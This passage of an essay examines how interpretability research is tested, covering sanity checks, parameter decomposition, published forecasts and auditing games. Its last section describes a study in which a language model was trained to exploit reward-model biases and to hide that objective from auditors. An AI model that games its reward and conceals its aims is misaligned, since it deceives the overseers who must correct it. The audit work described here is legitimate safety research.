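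### Whether saliency maps survived

Researchers kept developing saliency maps after 2018. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which introduces a new saliency method, includes Adebayo and colleagues' test and reports that its maps change as more layers become random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does the same for an image classifier. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), describes the tests and names Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM among the methods that failed. These three papers suggest that the control has become a normal part of introducing a new method, though they can't show how many people still use the methods that failed.

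There were good reasons to keep the general approach, since gradients and GradCAM had passed. Even Guided Backpropagation's failure turned out to depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained network and produced clearly different maps for a random one. If a picture has only one prominent object, the method may outline it for both networks, even though the outline is a reasonable answer for the trained one, so the original test could have been unfair.

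Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A method that highlighted the wrong pixels would still pass if it highlighted different wrong pixels for each network.

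## The list of anomalies and the rival framework of parameter decomposition

By the middle of 2025, interpretability researchers had accumulated failed baseline comparisons, unstable scores and disappointing control tests. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that many of the field's difficulties came from its basic assumptions rather than from separate faults that could be repaired one by one, and that the field had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Sharkey works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, and the post recommended a replacement framework that Sharkey's own team was developing.

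### A borrowed framework

Many researchers say mechanistic interpretability is too young to have a paradigm. Sharkey thought it had always had one, taken from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that models thinking with networks of simple units. Both already held that networks contain representations, which can be distributed over many neurons and can overlap.

Interpretability's methods also resemble those of neuroscience. Interpretability researchers collect the photographs that most activate a neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 to show that particular neurons in the brain are specialised. Ablation resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. The two fields have similar celebrated findings as well. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one that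 responded to Donald Trump. Sharkey considered this inheritance unfortunate, because neuroscientists have not got very far with this approach.

Within this framework, Sharkey distinguished two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers only had to show that a network contained structure people could interpret. Polysemantic neurons ended that wave, although neuroscientists had known of similar neurons for years under the name "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, followed by sparse autoencoders. It accumulated anomalies too, and for Sharkey, DeepMind's negative results on harmful requests were the last straw.

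This history depends on which field one places interpretability in. Sharkey granted that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say it has no paradigm yet.

### The anomalies

Every framework has anomalies, so a long list of them does not show that a framework is failing. By Lakatos's standard, it matters more whether researchers responded to the anomalies with new predictions or only patched the theory.

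**Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature.** Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is about sport. It is unclear whether "sport" is a feature of the model if the probe has to combine the activations in a complicated nonlinear way, or if the model never uses the information. Researchers have mostly responded with working definitions, such as "a direction in the activations". Tan (2024) objected in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* that defining features by a model's own representations is circular. If researchers look for a concept's direction and don't find it, they can blame the data, blame the model, or decide that the concept was not a feature, so the definition is a patch that no result can count against.

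**Features that need several dimensions.** In some language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, so locating a day takes two numbers. The circle is useful for arithmetic. If Monday is at zero and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, Friday is at four sevenths. Adding five days gives nine sevenths, a full turn plus two sevenths, which is Wednesday. An autoencoder might give each day its own entry and lose the order of the days.

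Researchers responded by allowing features with more than one dimension. For the circle, this leads to the new prediction that rotating the activations by a seventh of a turn should make the model's answer one day later. The general claim that features can have several dimensions is weaker, because nobody has a general way to tell where one such feature stops and another starts, so a researcher could call any group of directions a single feature.

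**Unexplained geometry.** Language models can represent the days of the week in a circle, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. If features were separate basic units, there would be no reason for this order. Superposition explains why a network crowds many directions together, but not why related meanings form circles and other regular shapes. Cataloguing more shapes only adds to what the theory has to explain.

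**Feature splitting.** One entry in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for this using the first letters of words. For each letter, it measured how well a single dictionary entry picked out words starting with that letter, and how much adding a second entry helped. The second entry made little difference for "N" but helped a lot for "L", so the autoencoder had apparently split "starts with L" in two.

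Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a small dictionary misses features that a larger one contains. They then trained a second autoencoder on the large dictionary and found that its entries often break down into combinations of entries from a smaller one. An entry for Einstein, for example, might break down into "scientist" and "Germany". If these findings hold, no size of dictionary gives a complete list of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues, who included Sharkey, recommended either looking for other units or choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task, which keeps the method but gives up the claim that it finds a model's basic units.

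An entry can also fail to activate on inputs it should cover because a more specific entry represents the feature instead, which is called **feature absorption**. Suppose that "starts with S" and "the word short" are directions at right angles, and that both have strength 1 when the word "short" appears. With separate entries, the autoencoder's sparsity term is λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. If the entry for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same activations alone at a strength of √2, which reduces the term to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an entry for "starts with S" that does not activate on "short". A researcher who used this entry to find every word starting with S would miss "short". *A is for Absorption* reports that the problem is worse in larger and sparser dictionaries.

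Researchers have responded to both problems with new designs, such as the Matryoshka autoencoder, which does better at keeping concepts apart. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes another, which Ayonrinde helped develop, that replaces sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation. Picking out one entry takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,000 and about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million, so splitting an entry is worthwhile only if it saves more bits elsewhere. The paper reports that this change prevented unwanted splitting. The change is more than a patch because it implies that each layer has a best dictionary size, a claim that could turn out to be false.

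**Representations spread over layers and heads.** Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit in terms of attention heads, but one function can be spread over several heads, and a representation can build up over several layers. Researchers have developed a separate method for each case, mostly as a patch for a problem they already knew about. For instance, a transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input using a few dictionary entries. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can contribute to several later layers. Sharkey complained that these partial solutions either contradict one another or fail to address the other anomalies.

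The record is therefore mixed, with more patches than predictions. Whether that amounts to a crisis depends partly on temperament. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, compares interpretability researchers with those who improve language models after their initial training. The latter also heard that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data or added little, but they did not declare a crisis and went on to make progress.

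Sharkey also chose which anomalies to list. The list omits some of the field's worst problems, such as Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit's score depends on how one ablates the rest of the network, and the thousands of contradictory explanations that fit a tiny XOR network equally well. Sharkey's proposed replacement has an answer to nearly everything on the list, but this is weaker evidence for it than if someone else had chosen the anomalies.

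### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders learn from the activations going into and out of a layer. Goodfire objects that these methods treat the layer's weights as a black box, and so reveal much about the data but little about how the network processes it. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves.

A layer's weights form a table W that turns a list of activations x into a new list, Wx. The method writes this table as a sum of simpler ones:

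W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each simple table, called a subcomponent, multiplies each incoming activation by the matching number in v, adds up the results, and outputs the vector u scaled by that total.

An invented layer has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, a + b and a − b. All four of its weights are 1 or −1. One subcomponent can compute the sum and another the difference. On the input (2, 2), the difference is 0, so removing the second subcomponent changes nothing. On (2, −2), the sum is 0, so removing the first changes nothing. Removing any single weight, however, would change the output on either input. The layer therefore needs only one subcomponent for each of these inputs, but all four weights.

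There are infinitely many ways to write a table as a sum, so the researchers need a reason to prefer one. They assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms at once. A model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue should not need the weights for that fact when completing a line of code. They therefore look for components that add up to the original weights, keeping each component as simple as possible and the number needed at any one time as small as possible.

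Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, put this into practice as follows:

1. They give the program more subcomponents than it should need, plus a remainder that makes the total exactly equal to the original weights.
2. A second network examines the model's activations on each token and gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
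3. The program weakens the subcomponents by multiplying each one by a number m between its importance and 1, so that the weights become m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 may lose any part of its strength.
4. The program compares the weakened model's output with the original's. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances to keep the two outputs close while making the importances small.
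5. Further penalties discourage a large remainder and subcomponents that are important on many tokens, because a subcomponent in constant use may be doing several jobs.

In the third step, the numbers come partly from random draws and partly from an adversary, a program that searches for the combination that does the most damage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the method that used only random draws.

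The model has to work under every combination because a weaker rule would allow a useless solution. Suppose the program created one component for each training text, important only on that text, and that component made the model produce the right output. If the program always removed all the other components, the model would perform perfectly, but the components would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. This solution fails if the program can leave any of the other components partly switched on, because they interfere with the output.

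### What it would solve, and what it has achieved

Sharkey was careful to say that parameter decomposition would resolve the anomalies "in theory":

| Anomaly | Proposed solution |
|---|---|
| No definition of a feature | A feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism |
| Features with several dimensions | They belong to mechanisms with several dimensions, which also set their boundaries |
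| Unexplained geometry | Activations are arranged to suit the mechanisms that will act on them |
| Splitting, absorption and missing features | Components have to add up to the original weights, which limits how many narrow ones the method can invent and leaves nothing out |
| Representations spread over layers and heads | A single component can include weights from several layers and heads |

Parameter decomposition is appealing in cases like the days of the week. If a model adds days with one mechanism that rotates a circle, that mechanism explains the circle, and researchers don't need to decide whether the days are one feature or seven. The guarantee that nothing is missing is less valuable, because a single component containing the whole network would also satisfy it. So would a decomposition in which researchers could explain a hundred small components but not the one large component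 that remained.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who included Sharkey, tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They gave the method 38,912 subcomponents, of which it used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important on any one token. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text as well as it had after about 12% of its training. With random ablations, the figure was 27%. They compared this with the 10% that Gao and colleagues had reported for an autoencoder on a single layer of GPT-4. They warned that the two models may not be comparable. GPT-4 was a frontier system of its time and is far larger than their model.

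Their most interesting result is evidence that the method avoids splitting. They ran the program with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their entries, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. Sharkey had suggested in 2025 that the approach would probably avoid splitting. Because this test could have shown otherwise, the result is the framework's best claim to being progressive in Lakatos's sense.

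Part of the result follows from the design, since training penalizes the redundancy that splitting produces. Autoencoders also split more when they are made sparser as well as larger, but the comparison varied only the number of subcomponents. The earlier version of the method had shown something like splitting when the team pushed harder for few active components. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team attributed this to a mathematical bug.

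The method also made progress on attention. Many language models have a "previous-token head", which seems to specialise in attending to the previous token. This model had one too, but Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that extended over all six heads in the layer. When they removed the interaction between the two, every head that had been attending to recent tokens stopped doing so. Anyone who treated the head as the natural unit would have found only part of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues have shown much less about components that extend over several layers, because they seldom grouped subcomponents into larger ones.

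To test whether the subcomponents were useful, they took one that helped the model complete emoticons such as ":)" and edited it by hand so that the model would write ":o" instead. They had picked a task that suited their method, as they acknowledged, and the edit worked. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere.

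The adversary exposed a more basic weakness, which is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original when the adversary weakened only those subcomponents. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, when the output bore no resemblance to the original.

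Bushnaq and colleagues replied that total robustness may be the wrong goal, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise that would never matter in practice. They suggested requiring robustness only to the ablations that people are likely to perform, though they said they had no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Their suggestion is sensible, but it weakens the argument against lookup tables, which relied on requiring robustness to every combination of ablations.

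### A test by outsiders

The team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when it announced the results. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one table of weights from each of three larger models. They showed a judge model four texts on which a component was active and a fifth from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With Goodfire's method, the judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 22% on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Cao and colleagues also removed components from the weights to change chosen features. Removing those picked by Goodfire's method was no more precise than removing components at random.

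They had a stake in the result because they were promoting their own method, which scored between 57% and 68% on the same test. They also decomposed one table at a time, whereas Goodfire had decomposed 24 together, and the original team might have chosen better settings. But scores on the two largest models stayed close to chance when they used a more lenient definition of when a component is active, and also when they separately added a training signal from their own method. For now, the claim that the original method is ready for large models has little support.

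Their own method ties each component of the weights to a feature in the activations. They left out the training terms that make components removable in any combination, because those terms had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. So they got their better scores without the requirement that Goodfire's argument against splitting depends on. They also showed mathematically that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, which makes it harder to present the two as rival frameworks.

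### Whether there was ever a good paradigm

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, had suspected this when Sharkey's post appeared. Shai replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" in one of the post's central passages and observed that the argument read just as well. Sharkey answered that the post had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a third wave. Parameter decomposition was designed to fix the second wave's anomalies, Sharkey said, so it would naturally resemble the second wave.

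Sharkey blamed the slow progress of neuroscience on the difficulty of studying brains, but Shai thought neuroscientists also lacked the right framework. Artificial networks provide some evidence for Shai's view, because researchers can record every neuron, change any weight and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If access had been the main obstacle, the framework borrowed from neuroscience should have done far better on them. Shai called this weak evidence, which seems right, because language models are much more complicated than anything the framework had explained before. Sharkey agreed that the framework might be wrong but thought the right one was probably closer to current ideas than Shai believed.

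Daniel Tan took a third position, that the field has candidates for a paradigm but no good one. Tan asked whether each candidate was well supported, applied widely and gave researchers something to build on. The mathematical description of how attention heads combine did well on all three, but Tan thought it was too low-level, like using chemistry to find out whether an animal has goals. Tan gave a low rating to the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, mainly because people invoke it after finding a direction and can seldom use it to predict one. Tan rated superposition higher but thought nobody had ruled out the alternatives. Five months later, in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Tan announced a move to more empirical work, out of an interest in models' goals and beliefs rather than their low-level mechanics.

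Some of this is a dispute over a word. Sharkey and Tan agree that researchers share a set of ideas and that these ideas have serious faults, and Sharkey doubted that the label made much difference to what anyone should do. Sharkey's disagreement with Shai does affect what researchers should do. If Sharkey is right, they should fix how they decompose networks, but if Shai is right, better decomposition methods may only produce tidier lists of parts.

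### Comparing rival explanations

Neither side can settle this by pointing to its own successes, because each judges success by its own framework's criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi looked for criteria independent of both frameworks. They started from a case in which two groups published contradictory mechanisms for the same small network, with no agreed way to choose between them.

They drew on several philosophical accounts of what makes an explanation good and defined each virtue mathematically where they could. Any explanation must make testable claims and describe a chain of causes. Beyond that, they give most weight to three virtues:

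- **Simplicity** can mean the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- **Fruitfulness** is how well it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **An explanation is hard to vary** if no small change would improve the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity.

For an explanation E, they express this balance as

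hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose that adding a special case improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 5 bits to describe. The score falls by 3, so the special case is not worth having. If every small change lowers the score, the explanation is hard to vary.

By these criteria, the usual autoencoder is too easy to vary, since a researcher can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active entries whenever the fit is poor. Parameter decomposition is more constrained, because its components must add up to weights that already exist. It also applies one method to attention and to ordinary layers of neurons, which counts as unification. But its users must still choose the strength of five training terms and of the adversary. The result on splitting counts for its fruitfulness, though the test on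 larger models counts against it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared clustering, autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs, but did not score parameter decomposition. They concluded that compact proofs were especially promising. A compact proof turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical guarantee that the network gets at least a certain share of answers right. For example, a network might receive two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and output the larger. Running it on all 10,000 pairs would prove its exact accuracy, but would require no understanding of how it works. If an explanation shows that the network processes each number separately and then compares the results, a proof might need only 200 checks, 100 for each number. If the explanation is wrong, the short proof will guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network achieves. A good explanation therefore allows a short proof whose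 guarantee is close to the network's actual accuracy.

This test is demanding, and much harder to pass by accident than a faithfulness test. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison is uneven, because autoencoders and circuit searches produce explanations, while compact proofs evaluate explanations that other methods have produced. The proofs were also bound to do well on accuracy and simplicity, because they measure both. The marks are the researchers' own judgements from a rubric. Even so, compact proofs received only a middling mark for appealing to general laws, and the other three methods did worse.

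Fruitfulness is more doubtful, because the guarantee covers only a stated range of inputs, and the inputs that matter for safety are often outside that range.

Scale is the main obstacle. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which many small effects that are harmless in practice add up to a large one. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 connections, each of which can shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.3. The proof must still allow for a total of 10, which may make the guarantee useless even though the explanation is essentially right. Goodfire's adversary ran into much the same difficulty with noise in supposedly unimportant components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds more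 of this noise.

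## Predictions published in advance

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria help people compare existing explanations, but researchers can still choose which results to count in an explanation's favour. They have less freedom to do this if they say in advance what would count as failure, which a few people in the field have tried to do.

### The call for falsifiable claims

The same year that *Zoom In* appeared, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition, and that researchers seldom said what result they would expect if their hypothesis were false. Pictures made this worse, because a striking picture makes people feel they understand the network, whether or not the picture is accurate.

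One of their examples concerns a neuron that responds to random static, in which each pixel is a little lighter or darker than grey. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all static, but static almost never looks plain grey. If an image has 10,000 pixels and each typically differs from grey by one unit, its total distance from plain grey is nearly always between 98 and 102 units. A researcher who trusted the program's image would conclude that the neuron detects grey squares. They would discover the mistake if they predicted the neuron's response to a real grey square and then checked it.

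Leavitt and Morcos also wanted controlled experiments on whether explanations help people. They cited one in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures, and another in which the maps helped only slightly.

Six years later, Lee and colleagues rated the hypotheses in mechanistic work as often weakly to moderately falsifiable. They thought that repairing a model requires a stable component to change, a predictable effect, and a clear criterion for success, which many current claims don't provide. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, researchers used chat-style text to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Whether that refutes the original claim depends on whether the researchers had limited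 it to chats, so it helps to write down a claim's scope before testing it.

### Casper's ten forecasts

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who had criticised the field's choice of tasks, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper, on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). The full list is in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on Manifold, where people bet on future events.

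| What the paper would include | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People judging whether the inputs that activate an entry make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2. Strengthening or weakening hand-picked entries | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4. Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
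| 5. Evidence that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while the autoencoder is active | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8. Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9. Training the model to withstand disturbances to the autoencoder's entries | 10% | No | −0.10 |
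| 10. Arbitrary edits to the model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | −0.05 |

Casper's scoring rule gives an item with probability p a score of 1 − p if the paper includes it and −p if it doesn't. The probabilities add up to 3.74 expected items and the paper included 3, so the total score is 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper, though full of "brilliant experiments", had underperformed.

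The forecasts were accurate. If a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, the average squared gap between probability and outcome is 0.022, while always guessing 50% would have given 0.25. But the forecasts were fairly easy. Casper noted that earlier papers had already done the first three kinds of thing, and several of the others required autoencoders to beat an established technique.

The −0.74 is weak evidence about the paper. If Casper's probabilities were right and the items were independent, there was about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would appear. The total also depends on who scores it. A reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments counted as a practical task, and Casper answered that Anthropic had picked convenient edits and had not compared them with any other method. That is a fair reading of the list, but if Casper had given the paper credit for item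 6, the total would have been +0.26. A more pessimistic forecaster who gave the last seven items no chance would have reached the same total without that credit.

Forecasting a single paper is also difficult because a team might publish a good result on one item separately, and the absence of an experiment doesn't show that it would have failed. Casper did not regard items 4 and 5 as interpretability.

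Casper nevertheless expressed a broader and growing concern that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work. The term refers to research that makes a company look safe without making its products safer. The forecasts can't support a claim about motives. They show that the team kept to familiar kinds of demonstration, which it would also have done if it had wanted to know first whether autoencoders worked on a large model. One reader made roughly this defence, adding that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments but not the one on scale.

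Manifold's question was a better test in one respect, because it covered anyone's work over the following year. The question was whether people would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. A "no" was always likely, because eight items had to include at least five of the seven difficult ones. The answer was no; the person who set the question presumed that nobody had managed it and allowed a short time for objections.

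### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the goal of the company's own research was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei named no test for whether the 2027 goal has been met. The essay's closest equivalent is a long-run ambition to give AI models a "brain scan", a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, but within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. So the 2027 goal is either less demanding than the brain scan or more optimistic than the bet. If it is more optimistic, people would learn little from seeing it missed, since Amodei already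 thought it might well take longer.

Anyone judging the goal would first have to fill in its details. "By 2027" could mean the start or end of the year. "Most" requires a list of problems, and nobody has a complete list for any model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders planted 50 problems in various models and Anthropic's tools found 30. The tools would have found 60%, but with so few problems, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The outsiders would also have to include some models without planted problems, because a tool that reported a problem in every model would be credited with finding all 50. Amodei acknowledged that the practice of interpretability was undeveloped, and he opposed mandating it by law partly because it was unclear what the law should require.

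Anthropic has written more precise goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one from February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" in success and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. It then compared its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic still judged its own work, but it had specified the comparison in advance.

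In early December 2026, the interpretability goal looks unmet. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also used interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved in several recent incidents, which is useful but easier than detecting such problems in time.

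An experiment from August gives more direct evidence on what the tools add. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. They asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The experiment doesn't directly test Amodei's goal, because the agents had to predict behaviour rather than find faults. Still, the negative result came from Anthropic's own research programme, where people had good reason to hope for a better one.

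Amodei had described a race between interpretability and the abilities of AI systems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the company has about thirteen months left to meet the interpretability goal. Without an agreed test for the goal, supporters will be able to claim partial success and critics failure, and both may be right.

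### Numerical pass marks

Precise pass marks are easier to set for a small network. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied one with 104,448 weights that reads sequences of brackets and reports, among other things, how many are still open. McCann set four pass marks before the analysis:

- **Behaviour.** The average gap between the explanation's output probabilities and the network's, on a standard measure, must be below 0.0001.
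- **Weights.** The mean squared error between the explanation's weights and the network's must be below 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that don't affect what the network does.
- **Causes.** The predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's activation with its average must have a correlation above 0.99.
- **Importance.** The predicted and measured increases in error from ablating one component must also have a correlation above 0.99.

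The network missed the first mark by a factor of 1.74. It passed the other three, but McCann acknowledged that those passes meant nothing. McCann had planned to write the algorithm by hand and compile it with Tracr, but instead built the explanation from the network's own weights, so it naturally matched the network.

The two correlations had a subtler problem. McCann first tried attribution patching, a common shortcut that uses the slope of the network's error at an activation's current value to predict the effect of changing that activation. The correlations for five networks ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and three were negative. Training pushes a network towards a point where its error is lowest, and the slope there is close to zero. If the error is x², where x is the activation, moving x from 0 to 1 raises the error by 1, but the shortcut predicts no change because the slope at 0 is 0.

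McCann switched to integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope along the whole path:

∫₀¹ 2x dx = 1

The prediction was exactly right, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. But adding up a function's slope between two points always gives the difference between its values at those points, so the prediction would have matched the measurement whether or not anyone understood the network.

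In the informative tests, McCann used the explanation of one network to predict the behaviour of others trained from different starting points, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann proposed that the networks perform the same computation but store it in different coordinates, as if someone had rotated the activations. If so, an autoencoder trained on one network should work on another after a suitable rotation, a prediction that could have failed. The autoencoder did worse on the second network than guessing the average activations, but after the rotation it explained nearly as much of the variation as on its own network. McCann found the same in nine Pythia models with 70 million weights each.

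McCann says the pass marks made failures "sharp instead of negotiable", and the rotation result supports this. But McCann changed the explanation and the method of prediction while keeping the pass marks, and those changes turned three tests into formalities. McCann had also changed the training procedure, because a penalty in the original plan would have kept the network's error about ten times too high to pass the first test. The paper discloses all of this, so readers can discount the passes. A stricter plan would have set the method of prediction in advance as well as the pass marks.

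### Time limits, and the case against them

Researchers who are exploring cannot set a criterion for success for something they have not yet found. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the post that announced its change of strategy, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends setting a time limit in advance instead. Researchers follow their curiosity until the time runs out, pausing every few days to ask what they have found. Then, preferably with someone from outside the project, they look for a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, and try to show that their findings help with it.

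The team aims to know within two weeks whether a research direction is working, and drops it if nothing suggests that it is. Researchers who reach the limit without a proxy task but want to continue should set a second limit and not extend it. The right length depends on how long the experiments take.

One weakness is that researchers may choose the proxy task after seeing their results. If they try ten unrelated tasks, and each has a 10% chance of making a worthless finding look useful, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. They can guard against this by repeating the successful test on new data. Some researchers don't need the limits. The DeepMind team regards Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic as unusually successful at exploratory work, though Lindsey finds proxy tasks useful mainly for checking a result at the end.

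A more serious objection is that rules like these would have stopped some of the best science. A reader of the post asked people to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and could consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they think researchers enjoy this kind of work and so already do more of it than its value justifies.

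They also replied that a time limit can be a check-in. Researchers may carry on after two weeks if they deliberately decide to, and if one approach fails, they can try another on the same problem. This answers much of the objection, because the limit applies to each attempt, not to the whole question. Astronomers could have abandoned many telescopes and methods and still kept looking for the shift in the stars that Copernicus's theory implied.

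This reply weakens the rule, though. If researchers can always decide to continue, Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer applies to them too. The limit of one extension is stricter, but it covers only exploration that hasn't produced a proxy task, and a determined researcher can usually find a proxy task.

Even so, check-ins can be useful. The DeepMind team later thought it had learned little about how promising autoencoders were from its first six months of work on them. It could have held thirteen check-ins in that time. None would have obliged the team to stop, but they might have led it to try practical tasks sooner.

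## Hidden-goal audits and other questions set by someone else

Setting a pass mark in advance stops researchers from changing the standard, but they still choose the question. The test is harder if someone else chooses the question. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a language model, and a second team tries to find the fault without knowing what it is. The second team can't skip the problems that its methods handle badly. It also can't decide afterwards that a partial explanation is good enough, because the first team knows the answer.

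The framework can fail in such a game in two ways. Its users may not find the fault, or they may find it no more often than people who only chat with the model. In the second case, interpretability has added nothing, however convincing its explanations look. Success is also stronger evidence than usual, because the auditors did not pick a question they expected to answer. Both results are informative only to the extent that the team that plants the fault is independent, since a team that hopes a method will succeed can choose a fault the method is likely to find.

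### The hidden-objective audit

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set the best-known question of this kind. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training, which they repeated in a simpler form on an openly available model:

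1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases. For example, reward models supposedly preferred answers that recommended films, wrote numbers with needless decimals or encouraged people to vote.
2. They trained the model to give answers that exploited these biases, but left five of the biases out of this stage.
3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective.

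In the replication, the model also exploited the five omitted biases. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective. This test was more relevant than most because a model that pursues an aim and won't admit to it is close to what safety researchers fear.

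How much interpretability contributed is less clear. The researchers had trained the original audit's autoencoder on the planted documents, which made it more likely to have entries for the planted biases. The auditors could also search for those documents directly. Semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact words, did this well, and Marks took that almost entirely as a sign that people need interpretability less than they had thought.

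Researchers could also find hints of the original model's biases without looking inside it or at its training data. Something about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. Even at the 1.2% rate, a batch of 100 samples would include at least one hint about 70% of the time.

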